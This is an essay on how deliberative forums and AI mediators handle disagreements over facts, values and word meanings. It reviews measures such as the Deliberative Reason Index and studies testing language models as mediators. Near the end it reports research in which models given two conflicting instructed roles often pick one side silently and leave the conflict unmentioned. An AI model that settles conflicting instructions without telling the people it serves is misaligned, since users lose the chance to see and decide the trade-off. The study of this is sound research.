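| Issue | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property-tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 0.515 | 0.803 |
| Electricity policies, Texas (the utility CPL) | 4 | 0.389 | 0.519 |
| Electricity goals, Texas (the utility WTU) | 5 | 0.243 | 0.330 |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 0.773 | 0.811 |
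| Australian head of state | 3 | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 0.651 | 0.647 |

The score rose by 0.134 on average for the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and hardly changed for the three prominent ones (the last three in the table). This pattern remained after a rough correction for the number of options. People's agreement on the best option rose in only four of the thirteen cases and fell slightly on average.

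A score can rise without any shared understanding if people copy the rankings of politicians they like. List and colleagues doubt that copying explains the whole rise, because the average rise was 0.147 among participants who did well on factual questions at the end and 0.052 among the rest. The timing also suggests that the discussions mattered. Half the New Haven participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. Each half's score on tax revenue rose mostly or entirely around the time that half discussed it.

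The calculation does not use words. The computer finds the ordering that fits the most people, and a researcher then decides what to call it. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) argues that the usual account of how discussion produces such an ordering assumes a lot of shared meaning. Suppose a group agrees that its choice is between productivity and fairness. For that agreement to make everyone's ranking fit one line, the group must also agree about what each policy would do, and must use "productive" and "fair" so that the more productive of any two policies is always the less fair. If people use "fair" in different ways, they may all say that the debate is about productivity and fairness even though their rankings fit no common line.

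A difference in meaning can therefore lower the score, but so can other things. Imagine three people choosing between wind, gas and nuclear power. Priya and Tom both want the "cleanest" source. Priya means the one with the lowest carbon emissions, and ranks them wind, nuclear, gas. Tom means the one with the least hazardous waste, and ranks them wind, gas, nuclear. Lena wants a steady supply and ranks them gas, nuclear, wind. Each puts a different option last, so the score is two thirds, the lowest possible. The score would be the same if Priya and Tom meant the same thing by "clean" but Priya worried more about the climate and Tom more about waste. And if Tom agreed to use "clean" for carbon alone, he would still worry about waste, so he would have no reason to change his ranking and the score would not change.

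The score can also be perfect when people use a word in opposite ways. As Ottonelli and Porello note, a ranking that fits a line also fits the same line reversed. A tenant may call a strict rent cap the fairest policy and no cap the least fair, while a landlord says the reverse. Both rankings fit the line from strict cap to no cap, whether the two people have different ideas of fairness or share one idea but disagree about what rent caps do.

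The Australian poll shows how much depends on the researcher's label. In 1999 the participants ranked a republic with a directly elected president, a republic with a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Before they deliberated, the best-fitting line put the directly elected president in the middle. Afterwards it put the appointed president there, and the number who ranked that option first had risen from 69 to 209. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, suggest that campaigners had first persuaded people to see the choice as between elitist and non-elitist options, and that discussion led them to see it as between a republic and a monarchy. The later label fits well, but the earlier one is less convincing, since the directly elected president was surely the least elitist option and should have been at one end. "How much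 power politicians would have over the choice of head of state" would fit the earlier order better. Under either label, the participants seem to have changed their view of what the choice was about, and the score fell from 0.828 to 0.776.

### Agreeing on what counts

Dryzek and Niemeyer's own subject is meta-consensus, which is agreement about which values, beliefs and options deserve consideration. It comes in three forms:

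- Normative meta-consensus: people accept each other's values as legitimate but may disagree about which should come first.
- Epistemic meta-consensus: people accept that each other's factual beliefs are credible and relevant but may not share them.
- Preference meta-consensus: people agree on which options are acceptable, or on how to structure the choice between them. Ordering the options along one line is one way to do this.

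They illustrate the scheme with the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. Before a citizens' jury of twelve people discussed its future, Dryzek and Niemeyer found three points of view:

| Group | Main value | Belief about the road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The community's needs | It helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
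| Optimists | The environment, but the community too | It helps the environment | Keep it |

None of the groups was hostile to the others' values, so they had a normative meta-consensus from the start. Many of the jurors still thought that the community could benefit only if the environment was harmed. During the discussion, they came to doubt that the road did much for the community, and they gave more weight to the claim that any open road would encourage further development. By the end, they saw the choice as one between closing the road and all the other options. At the beginning, no option had been the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors, but seven now favoured closing the road.

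The scheme has a place for values, beliefs and preferences but none for meanings, so a researcher has to put a definitional dispute under one of those three headings. Optimists and Preservationists appear to disagree about a fact, whether the road helps the environment. But the Optimists think the road might help because tourists would draw attention to the rainforest, while one complaint about the road was that soil washing off it damaged coral reefs. Both claims could be true. If both groups accepted them, they might still disagree about which effect was greater, or they might find that one had been talking about public support for conservation and the other about soil and coral, and a researcher would have to ask them to find out which.

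Normative meta-consensus is also easier to reach when nobody asks what a value involves. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research in which people largely agree that basic values are legitimate in the abstract but differ over how to rank them and apply them to particular cases. Part of that agreement may be verbal, since almost anyone can accept "freedom" as a legitimate value if they can define it themselves.

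A similar doubt applies to one of Dryzek and Niemeyer's examples of successful mediation, in which environmentalists might accept "responsible development" because they expect something worse without a deal. Dryzek and Niemeyer present this as a compromise that people knowingly accept. They may be right, but a developer might sign the same agreement believing that "responsible development" allows twice as many houses as the environmentalists think it does.

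One could extend the scheme with a fourth kind of meta-consensus, in which people accept several uses of a word as reasonable and keep track of which one a speaker means. Groups that follow Chalmers's advice to number a word's senses would be trying to reach this meta-consensus.

### Whether reasons and choices match

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures a related idea. The idea is that if people understand an issue in the same way, how much any two of them agree about the considerations should match how much they agree about what to do.

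To calculate the index, researchers ask each participant to sort about 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". For the Bloomfield Track, these included "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree" and "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism". Participants then rank a handful of policies, which in this case ranged from closing the road to covering it with bitumen. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between the two sortings and the correlation between the two rankings. Each correlation runs from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match.

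If the two correlations are equal, the pair is perfectly consistent. On a graph with one correlation on each axis, such pairs lie on a diagonal line, and the distance of any other pair from the line is the difference between its correlations divided by the square root of two. Three invented pairs show how this works:

| Pair | Match on considerations | Match on policies | Distance from the line |
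|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons, similar choices | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Similar reasons, opposed choices | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.85 |
| Opposed reasons, opposed choices | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The last pair disagree about nearly everything, but their disagreement makes sense, so they do as well as possible. The researchers combine all the pairs' distances into a group score. A random scatter gives a score near 0, and most groups score between 0 and 1.

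The twelve Bloomfield Track jurors made up 66 pairs. Their score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, the largest increase among the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. Scores rose in 16 of the forums and fell in the other three. One of those three had 152 participants, only 52 of whom were in the analysis, and its score fell from 0.14 to 0.02. In the study's statistical model, taking part in a forum raised a person's score by about 0.11, and groups did better if they began by working out their own rules for the discussion.

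Most of these results only compare a group's scores before and after deliberation, but *How Deliberation Happens* also reports two control groups that answered the surveys without deliberating. In a Swedish study, the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while two deliberating groups rose from 0.34 to 0.53 and from 0.43 to 0.67. In an Australian study of genome editing, the control group rose from 0.43 to 0.45 and the jury from 0.34 to 0.47. So the deliberating groups probably did not improve just because they had seen the questions before.

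Of the three measures, this one is the most likely to detect a difference in meaning, because participants respond to statements as well as rank options. Suppose two jurors strongly agree that World Heritage areas should have no "development", but one thinks the word covers surfacing an existing road and the other thinks it covers only new buildings. The first wants to close the road and the second wants to pave it. If they understand words in several of the statements differently, their match might be 0.6 on considerations and −0.2 on policies, which puts them 0.57 from the line. They then discover the difference and sort the statements again. Their match on considerations falls to 0.2 while their match on policies stays at −0.2, which halves their distance from the line to 0.28. The index improves although neither has changed their mind about the road.

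Poor reasoning could have put jurors in the same position at the start. A juror might oppose development in every sense but not have noticed that a bitumen road would encourage it. Niemeyer and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the low first score in the Bloomfield Track case. In their view, misleading claims from both environmental and development interests had split people into camps even though they agreed on much of what mattered.

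The direction in which a pair moves offers a clue. The jurors who clear up a word will sort the statements differently, while the juror who notices a contradiction is more likely to rank the policies differently. In the Bloomfield Track case, agreement on policies rose to match the existing agreement on considerations, which fits Niemeyer and colleagues' explanation better than a misunderstanding about words. This is only a clue, because people also sort statements differently when they learn new facts, and may change their ranking once they understand what an option involves.

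Niemeyer and colleagues might reply that they don't need to separate the two causes. They say that deliberators build a shared framework for working out what others mean, so they could argue that a group that has cleared up a word has made the kind of progress the index should reward. That seems right for judging whether a forum went well, but a mediator deciding whether to explain a word or let people argue about values needs to know which cause was at work.

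A high score also doesn't guarantee that people understand each other. Two jurors who sort the statements alike and both put "stabilise specific trouble spots" first would lie exactly on the line, even if one pictures gravel on two steep slopes and the other pictures concrete along half the road.

### Looking for changes of meaning in the discussions

Recordings of the discussions could show what the surveys leave out. Researchers have used transcripts to trace how ideas become recommendations, to classify how citizens reason and express disagreement, and to check whether more privileged participants dominate. These questions differ from whether a group stopped to settle what a word meant, how it did so and what changed afterwards. No study of a deliberative poll or citizens' assembly appears to have separated changes in what people mean from changes in what they think, even among recent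 studies that use language models to analyze the transcripts.

The best-documented argument over a label in this literature comes from a mediated dialogue whose participants were not randomly selected. Dryzek and Niemeyer retell how 60 to 70 people met in Colorado to advise the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist said the discussion needed to shift from AIDS as a "moral issue" to AIDS as a "public health issue", and refused to help move the plan forward until the group had addressed this. The Christians said it was entirely a moral issue, and that if people stopped seeing it that way, they would go on putting themselves in danger.

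Both sides wanted to reduce suffering and death, and both presumably knew what "moral" meant. They negotiated over how to describe the problem because they expected the description to affect what people did. A definition would not have helped, and the group never settled on a label. Its members wrote that prevention should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives" and agreed on specific measures, including moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians still disliked. Since each side kept objecting to something it had accepted, both probably understood what they had agreed to. Their differences remained, and when a later conversation turned to whether being gay was a lifestyle choice, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

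One case of this kind can't show how often groups need to settle a term or whether doing so helps them. To find out more, organisers could describe several landlords in detail before and after a deliberative poll, and ask participants whether each one is exploiting the tenants and whether the law should stop what the landlord is doing. If people's answers about "exploiting" changed and their answers about the law did not, the discussion would probably have changed how they used the word and not what they wanted done.

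The organisers could also test whether clarification makes a difference. Deliberative polls already assign people to small groups at random, so they would only have to tell half the moderators to ask what people mean by the disputed word, and then compare how the two sets of groups answered the second survey. Comparing groups where somebody happened to ask with the rest would not be enough, because the groups that asked may be more patient or better informed to begin with.

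## Whether language models can identify the source of a disagreement

A moderator has to notice that a word may be the problem before asking what people mean by it. A language model could help if it can read a conversation and tell whether the speakers disagree about facts, values or the meaning of words. Researchers have tested parts of this skill separately. Some have asked models to tell facts from values, without including differences in meaning, while others have asked models to find those differences but mostly left out values.

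### Wilson, Smith and the day-care centre

*Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) studied whether people can tell two sources of conflict apart: causal disagreements, about which actions lead to which outcomes, and moral disagreements, about what is desirable. The paper uses "moral" broadly enough to include wanting a company to make money. The distinction is close to Stevenson's contrast between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude.

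Ninety-five Americans read a four-line conversation between two personnel managers. Wilson wants to open a day-care centre at the company for employees' children, and Smith thinks this is a bad idea. In the causal version, Wilson says the centre might reduce absenteeism and so help profits, and Smith replies that it would expose the company to legal liability. In the moral version, Wilson says opening the centre is the right thing for a company that calls itself a family. Smith replies that it isn't fair to spend company money on a benefit for only some employees.

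The readers then rated statements about the source of the conflict, such as "They disagree because they have conflicting values." On a scale where 5 means the most disagreement of that kind, their average ratings were:

| Version of the conversation | Causal disagreement | Moral disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4.08 | 2.15 |
| Moral | 3.26 | 3.54 |

People easily recognised the causal conflict. In the moral version, they saw almost as much causal as moral disagreement, and the difference between the two ratings was just short of statistical significance.

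In *LLMs as mediators*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024) then gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models could distinguish causal statements from moral ones much as people do. But when they diagnosed the moral version of the conversation, they rated the causal disagreement higher and the moral disagreement lower than people had. This tendency was especially strong for GPT-4 when it rated statements about the day-care centre rather than about conflict in general. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 and the human readers on both sets of statements.

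A mediator with this bias might ask Wilson and Smith to collect figures on absenteeism and insurance. They would be better informed but would still disagree about whether the centre was fair to employees without children.

The models were less clearly wrong about Wilson and Smith. Their answers were compared with the judgments of human readers, who could barely separate the two kinds of disagreement in the moral version. The readers may have had good reason for this, since the four lines don't rule out that Wilson and Smith also expect different results from the centre.

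The models are also outdated. A journal of the Association for Computing Machinery published the study in 2026, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023. Current models are far more capable, so the older models' ratings don't show how well a mediator built today would do. The study does show that a model can sort statements into the right categories and still misjudge a conversation, so developers have to test both abilities.

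Neither study has a category for definitional disputes, although one of the researchers' examples may contain one. To illustrate a moral difference, Koçak and colleagues describe two people who agree that a day-care centre would help parents but not employees without children. One thinks the centre would make the company more inclusive, because helping parents shows care. The other thinks it would make the company less inclusive, because some employees would get nothing. Both think a company should be inclusive, so they may disagree about what "inclusive" means.

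Under Chalmers's method, the two people would discuss whether the company should pay for the centre without using the word "inclusive". If they now gave the same answer, they had disagreed only about the word. Different answers would show a value disagreement about whom the company should spend its money on. A questionnaire with one scale for causes and another for morals can't distinguish these outcomes, and a reader who noticed the problem with "inclusive" would have nowhere to record it.

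The label may affect how serious a conflict seems. In a later experiment, Koçak and colleagues told 475 people why two managers disagreed. Participants expected more bad feeling and a lower chance of agreement when the source was moral than when it was causal. An earlier attempt with 463 people had not found this difference on its combined measure, so the effect may not be robust. If the effect is real, a tool that mislabels a definitional dispute as moral could make it look harder to resolve than it is.

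### From four lines to a transcript

Short invented conversations contain little except the clues that researchers put there. *Discerning What Matters*, a study of moral reasoning, gives a reason to distrust results from such material. It compared six leading language models with professional philosophers and with people with no special training. The models generally did better than the untrained people on the kind of ethical story that researchers commonly use. But on new stories that buried the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones, several of the models did worse than the untrained people. A transcript of a public meeting is much more like these new stories.

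Singh's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, used test material closer to what a mediator has to read. Singh gave three small language models six invented discussions of public safety and asked them to list the values that speakers appealed to, the conflicts between those values and the points on which speakers agreed. Two people had marked up the same discussions to provide an answer key.

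The two people marked 28 items in common, but the first also marked 43 others and the second marked 13 others. When they compared notes, they kept most of the first person's extra items and less than a quarter of the second's. If two careful readers overlap this little, a model that fails to match the final key isn't necessarily misreading the discussion.

Conflicts between values were particularly difficult for a model to find. While developing the instructions, Singh tried them on another small model with debates from the House of Commons. In the first round, 74 per cent of the values that the model listed matched the key, but only 11 per cent of the conflicts between values did. Models persistently confused a conflict between speakers with one speaker weighing two options. The models were old and small, and the instructions were an early version, so the 11 per cent is a poor estimate of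 what is possible now. Still, the results suggest that naming the values in a debate is easier than working out who is opposing whom.

Singh's scheme has no category for disagreements about what words mean either. If two members of parliament agreed about what the police should record but argued over whether to call it "surveillance", a model using the scheme could report their argument as a conflict of values or leave it out.

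Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) also studied AI mediation in *From Moderation to Mediation*, but they had models assess the fairness and emotional dynamics of online quarrels rather than their source. Those assessments could help a mediator calm people down, but they may not show whether a quarrel is over a word or a value, because both kinds can be equally heated.

### An agreement to learn Torch

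The most detailed test of whether models can find differences in meaning, *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), starts from conversations in which nobody seems to disagree. In one example, an engineer has some debugging to do and accepts a technical lead's instruction to study Torch first. The lead means an old piece of software written for the programming language Lua, but a week later it turns out that the engineer has studied its modern relative, PyTorch.

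This is a verbal agreement, like Susan and Fred's plan to meet "biweekly". To spot one, a mediator needs to work out what each person means by a word they all use, much as with a definitional dispute.

Asking the lead and the engineer whether they disagree would not help, because each thinks the matter is settled. Reading the transcript more carefully may not help either, since neither of them hesitated or contradicted the other. Liu and colleagues therefore define the problem by what people would do after the conversation. For any open issue *x*, such as which software the engineer should learn, participant *i* would make a commitment:

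*c*ᵢ(*x*) = *C*(*x*; *r*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *u*)

The symbol *C* stands for whatever process turns the things in brackets into a commitment. Here *u* is what everyone said aloud, and *r*ᵢ is the participant's public profile, such as their job. The other two are private: *g*ᵢ is what the participant wants but has not mentioned, and *a*ᵢ is what they take for granted. The hidden disagreements are the issues on which at least two people's commitments differ:

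*M* = {*x* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≠ *c*ⱼ(*x*) for some participants *i* and *j*}

The lead's commitment is the Lua software and the engineer's is PyTorch, so the choice of software belongs to *M*.

The definition applies regardless of why the commitments differ. Suppose two members of a housing committee agree to "treat tenants fairly", but one would freeze rents and the other would not. The issue of rents belongs to *M* whether they understand "fairly" differently or agree on its meaning but disagree about the effects of rent freezes. Finding a hidden disagreement therefore does not, by itself, identify its source.

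### Asking each person separately

A language model looks for members of *M* by reading the transcript and the public profiles and writing a few multiple-choice questions. Each participant answers alone. If two of them choose different options, they may have a hidden disagreement, and the participants themselves judge whether it is real. In the Torch case, the model could ask which software the engineer will study and offer the Lua version and PyTorch as options.

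With this division of labour, the model only has to guess where two people might disagree and offer options that would separate them. It doesn't have to decide whether they do disagree, or predict which person would choose which option.

Liu and colleagues could not get a complete list of hidden disagreements from real transcripts, so they had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, generate 300 test conversations. For each one, it first created two coworkers and planted several differences between their private assumptions. It then wrote a work meeting in which both used the same phrases without revealing what they meant by them. To score a set of questions, the researchers had a second model answer them as each coworker, with access to that coworker's private thoughts. GPT-5.4 checked each question on which the two answers differed, and rejected it if the difference was trivial, if the coworkers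 had already argued about it openly, or if an earlier question had covered it.

Liu and colleagues sort the questions into three groups:

- *A* contains the questions that revealed a planted difference.
- *B* contains those that revealed a real difference nobody had planted.
- *C* contains those that both colleagues answered alike or that the check rejected.

*Precision* is the share of questions that succeeded, leaving out group *B*, and *recall* is the share of planted differences that the questions found:

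precision = |*A*| / (|*A*| + |*C*|)

recall = planted differences found / all planted differences

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a model can't score well by asking about everything or by asking only one safe question.

In one invented meeting, Nina and Leo work on software that flags possible insider trading, and agree to reduce "redundant output". Nina means several alerts that give human analysts the same information. Leo means repeated links in the underlying data. The meeting contains four planted differences. One model asked five questions. Four of them revealed one difference each, and the fifth repeated an earlier question. The model's precision was 4/5, its recall was 4/4, and its F1 score was 0.89.

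GPT-5.4 scored zero on the same meeting, which reflects the scoring as well as the model. Two of its questions revealed real differences but got no credit because nobody had planted those differences. It also asked about "redundant output", and Nina and Leo gave different answers, but the check rejected the question, classing their difference as already visible in the conversation. The check had accepted the other model's question about the same planted difference as revealing something hidden. Scores for a single conversation are therefore unreliable, though averages over 300 conversations should be steadier.

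### What the transcript leaves out

The scores are percentages averaged over the 300 conversations. The two models with "8B" in their names are small, with about eight billion parameters.

| Model and task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, listing disagreements directly | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4, writing questions | 44.7 | 57.7 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.4, writing questions with private context | 85.3 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
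| Qwen3-8B, writing questions | 37.5 | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, writing questions with private context | 80.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| IoA-Prober-8B, writing questions | 50.5 | 53.9 | 51.8 |

When Liu and colleagues asked nine models to write questions instead of directly listing disagreements, every model's F1 score rose, by 13.5 points on average.

Giving the model private context, meaning each colleague's unspoken goals, assumptions and thoughts, made a larger difference. With this context, the small Qwen3-8B did much better than GPT-5.4 did without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that missing information, rather than weak reasoning, limits the models.

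The conclusion is convincing, although the 84.4 figure overstates how well a mediator could do with good information. The private assumptions came from the same process that planted the differences, so finding the differences with those assumptions available mostly requires comparing two descriptions. Real people's private views aren't so neatly listed. Newer models may guess better from a transcript alone, but if the lead's words fit both kinds of Torch equally well, a model still has to guess or ask.

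Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write better questions. They first trained it to imitate useful questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 training conversations, then used reinforcement learning on 1,200 conversations, with its F1 score as the reward. The resulting model, IoA-Prober-8B, scored 51.8, which was not significantly better than GPT-5.4's 49.5. A small model can therefore match a much larger one on this task. But the training and test conversations came from the same generator, so the model could have learned patterns specific to that generator rather than how people misunderstand one another.

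A study of 18 real working meetings with 43 participants makes this less of a worry. Three models wrote questions from each transcript, and the participants answered them without knowing which model had written them. They then judged whether each question that had divided them was valid. IoA-Prober-8B found an average of 2.89 valid hidden disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. Of the 43 participants, 27 chose IoA-Prober-8B's questions as the best set.

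The figure of 2.89 includes every disagreement that at least one participant called valid. It falls to 1.89 if a majority had to agree, and to 1.22 if everyone did. Liu and colleagues defend the looser rule because the person with the unusual interpretation may be the only one who recognises the problem. That is reasonable, but a multiple-choice question can make people take a position on something they had never considered. Two colleagues who choose different deadlines for a task may not have had any deadline in mind when they left the meeting. Finding this out would still be useful to them, but it would not show that they had misunderstood each other.

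A further experiment suggests that identifying a particular disagreement helps more than just asking participants to think again. Teams of AI agents worked on problems in which each agent had information that the others lacked. They solved 24.6 per cent of the problems after ordinary discussion and 26.2 per cent when they also had to reconsider whether they still disagreed. When questions from IoA-Prober-8B showed them where their answers differed, they solved 35.4 per cent. With less useful questions from Qwen3-8B, which led to about as much extra discussion, they solved only 27.7 per cent. These were AI agents solving problems with correct answers, so the result may not carry over to citizens who disagree about a law.

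### Six kinds of hidden disagreement

Liu and colleagues sorted both the planted differences and the ones from real meetings into six types. A landlord and a tenants' group who agree to "fix the damp before winter" could misunderstand each other in all six ways:

| Type | What the two sides might assume | Planted | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional: one term, different meanings | "Damp" means mould, or water coming through a wall | 24.2% | 18.1% |
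| Referential: different particular things in mind | "The survey" is the council's, or the landlord's | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Criterial: different standards for success | The damp is fixed if the walls pass a test, or if no mould returns by spring | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Scopal: different limits to the task | The work covers the flats only, or the stairwell too | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Presuppositional: one side takes something for granted | The landlord assumes that tenants will move out during the work | 4.8% | 7.8% |
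| Procedural: different methods | Workers will repaint the walls, or replace the pipes | 13.3% | 20.7% |

A few cases fitted none of these types.

Even the main example is hard to classify. Liu and colleagues treat the difference over "Torch" as definitional, but one could also call it referential, since the lead and the engineer had different pieces of software in mind.

The 24.2 per cent figure doesn't show how common definitional disagreements are, because it mostly reflects how the researchers built the conversations. They required at least one definitional difference in each. A sample of 60 conversations checked by two human judges contained 240 planted differences, or four per conversation, so one definitional difference in each would already make up 25 per cent.

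The 18.1 per cent figure comes from real meetings, but mostly those of research and software teams whose members shared the same goals. It also describes hidden disagreements, whereas people in a moral dispute know they are arguing. The 116 findings behind the figure include repeats, because two or three models sometimes found the same disagreement. Merging the repeats left 87.

The method also steered the models away from values. The instructions for inventing conversations told GPT-5.4 to avoid cases where one person merely thinks something is more important than the other does. The instructions for writing questions told models to focus on what people meant, and gave "How important is quality to you?" as an example of a bad question. This makes sense in a tool for preventing muddled projects, but value disagreements are often about what matters more, so the method can't show how common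 value disagreements are compared with definitional ones.

The share also depends on what counts as definitional. People who disagree about whether someone has "fixed" the damp can be described as having different standards for success or as using "fixed" differently. A dispute over whether "the damp" includes the stairwell is about both the limits of the task and what the phrase covers. If all the criterial and scopal cases counted as definitional, the share would rise from 18.1 to 66.4 per cent in the real meetings and from 24.2 to 65.7 per cent in the invented ones.

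That broader count would include too much. The landlord may prefer the test on the walls because it is cheap, and the tenants may prefer to wait until spring because they would have to live with the mould. They could stop using the word "fixed" and still disagree about when the landlord can stop paying for repairs. To classify such a case, someone would have to ask whether the two sides would still hold different standards once they both saw the difference, and the six types don't record this.

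### Looking for ambiguous words

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of a simpler method, in which a program finds the most ambiguous words in a transcript and asks people what they mean by them. In one, GPT-5.4 wrote questions about the phrases with the most senses in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and its F1 score was 2.2. In the other, GPT-5.4 itself chose the four expressions that seemed most open to interpretation, and it scored 9.7. When it could ask about anything, it scored 49.5.

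Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, did far better with the second version, scoring 39.9 compared with 43.0 without the restriction. The two models chose expressions that matched the planted differences about equally often, and differed mainly in the options they offered. GPT-5.4 often listed general senses of a phrase, and both colleagues' interpretations fell under the same one. For "redundant output", for example, a dictionary might distinguish "unnecessary" from "repeated", but Nina and Leo would both choose "repeated". Gemini more often wrote options that separated the two colleagues' likely meanings.

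Training also helped less with definitional differences than with most other types. IoA-Prober-8B found 49.1 per cent of the definitional differences that Liu and colleagues had planted, compared with 61.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. It found 65.4 per cent of the differences in standards. Someone who mainly wants to catch definitional differences might therefore do better with GPT-5.4, despite its slightly lower overall score.

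### Using the questions on people who are arguing

In an open dispute, a mediator could reverse the question method by looking for answers that match. Ana and Ben could each say, without seeing the other's answers, whether paid kidney donors would end up worse off, whether the law should forbid the payments, and whether the payments are exploitation. If they agreed on the first two questions but not the third, that would suggest they disagree only about what "exploitation" means.

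As with Chalmers's method, finding no remaining conflict is weaker evidence than finding one, because the next question might reveal a conflict. IoA-Prober-8B missed nearly half of the planted differences, so if its questions revealed no conflict between Ana and Ben, a mediator could not safely tell them that they agree.

Testing models on this task would also require disputes with known causes. The small overlap between Singh's two annotators suggests that labelling transcripts is an unreliable way to identify those causes. Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models judge whether answers followed OpenAI's published rules for its own models. The models agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the wording of the rules differently. A model judging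 whether two people mean the same thing by "harm" will also have its own interpretation of the word.

Researchers could avoid this by deciding the cause of each dispute before writing it, as Liu and colleagues did with their hidden disagreements. They could write several disputes that open with the same sentences, give the speakers different private views in each, and let the model question the speakers before it chooses among verdicts such as merely verbal, factual and value. A model that relied on what people usually mean by "exploitation" would give the same verdict on all of them and often be wrong. Some disputes should be partly verbal, since a model could otherwise do well by learning that every dispute has a single cause.

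### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

Even a model that can identify a conflict may not mention it while working on another task. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) instructed models to act as two opposing characters at once, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs included a cautious and a helpful assistant, a buyer and a seller, and a utilitarian and a deontologist, who judges acts by rules or duties. Under these instructions, the models answered ordinary requests that did not mention the characters, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horse races. They also answered a direct question about whether the two characters were compatible.

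| How the response treated the conflict | Asked directly | During an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the two could not both be satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Did not mention it | 4% | 50% |

Across the three ways of wording the instructions, the models followed one character and dropped the other in 45 per cent of responses, offered a compromise in 30 per cent, and kept the two views separate in 23 per cent. Lee and colleagues had another language model rate how far each response leaned towards one character, and it rated 35 per cent of the compromises as leaning one way. For the buyer and the seller, 62 per cent of the compromises favoured the buyer.

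The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models handled the conflict. Asking a model to answer as each of two characters made it more likely to present two separate views, while combining the characters' traits in one description made it more likely to choose a side.

This is indirect evidence about mediators, because the five models were small or medium-sized, each gave a single reply in English, and the conflict was between instructions rather than people. A person who asks about a bet may also have no use for a comment on the model's instructions, so not mentioning the conflict was probably harmless in some cases. Asking whether two characters are compatible suggests that they might not be, so the 96 per cent that raised the conflict had a hint. The gap also varied widely between models. It was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to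 mention the conflict without being asked.

The results still give developers reason not to rely on a test that only asks a model what two people disagree about. Lee and colleagues put both sides of the conflict in the instructions, so the models had the information that was missing from the Torch conversation, but half of the models' responses to ordinary tasks left it out. A mediator usually has to write a summary or statement that a group can accept, so a test should check whether the model includes in that text a difference in meaning that it can identify when asked.

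## What AI mediators do with disputed words

The best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, mainly writes statements that a whole group can accept. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of public argument inspired its design. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and published the results in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

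If two members of a group use "fair" differently, an AI mediator could explain the difference, avoid the word, or use it in a sentence that both members accept because each reads the word in their own sense. What it does depends largely on what its designers trained it to do.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The participants never talk to each other. The machine works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room before proposing a deal. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

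1. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The machine writes several statements meant to express what the group has in common.
3. Each person rates how far they agree with each statement and how good its argument is, then ranks the statements.
4. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement.
5. The machine writes revised statements using the opinions and critiques, and the group rates and ranks these too.
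6. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine simulates an election to choose what to show people. A language model, which the researchers had trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly, drafts 16 candidates. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote. The machine then combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method. If one candidate would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, this method picks it.

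The second model learned to make these predictions mostly from earlier participants' rankings, and partly from their quality ratings. A candidate therefore wins if the model predicts that people will rank it highly. The training did not check whether the people who liked a statement understood it the same way.

### Preferences, agreement and the citizens' assembly

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. These mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate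 panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

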